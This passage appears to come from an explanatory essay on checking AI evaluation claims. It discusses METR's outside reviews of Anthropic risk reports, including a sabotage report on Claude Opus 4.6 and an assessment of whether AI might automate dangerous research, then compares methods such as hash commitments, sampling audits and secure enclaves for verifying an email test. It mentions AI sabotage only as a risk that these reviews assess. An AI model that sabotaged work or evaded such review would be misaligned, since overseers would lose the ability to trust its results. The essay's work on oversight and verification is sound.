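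METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports, including an unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its updated review of a section on whether AI might automate dangerous research also considered private evidence from its previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report reviewed there, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Private access didn't stop METR from criticising the report in public. In its original review of that section, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. METR agreed partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

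Such a reviewer still depends on the company to provide the relevant documents, and may never learn about evidence that the company left out of even the unredacted version. Readers also have to trust the reviewer. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on private evidence, so readers can at least tell when they are relying on that trust.

METR's own publications can raise the same problem. Sato, a METR employee, listed the redactions from a report involving OpenAI. They included some longer extracts from a model's reasoning, and Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. The list is helpful, but an insider's assurance is weaker evidence than an outside review.

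The email team could ask an outsider to read the 312 MAIL-02 emails and publish a short statement on whether the catalogue describes them fairly, whether the team's reason for withholding them is sound, and whether anything in them would change how readers interpret the 30% success rate. This would take perhaps a day or two, far less time than a new test.

The table compares what each method could establish about the email test.

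| Method | Are the files unchanged? | Does the record include every run? | Are the verdicts correct? | Has another team replicated the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Yes, since the team published the digest | No | No | No |
| Sampling audit | Only with a hash commitment | No | Yes, within a stated error rate, if the records are genuine | No |
| Signed run record with anchoring | Yes, since the service signed the record | Only runs made with the tool | No, although it shows what the program printed | No |
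| Outside team runs the original emails | Only with a hash commitment | Yes for its own runs, but not for the original ones | Yes for its own runs, if it checks the judge | No, this is a reproduction |
| Outside team writes new emails and builds its own harness | No | Yes for its own runs, but not for the original ones | Yes for its own runs, if it checks the judge | Yes, if the rates agree within a stated margin |
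| Secure enclave | Yes during the test, and since an earlier date with a hash commitment | Only that test | Only that the agreed scoring program ran | No, unless an outside team supplies its own test |
| Outside review of redactions | No | Only if the reviewer receives the full run history | Only if the reviewer checks them | No |
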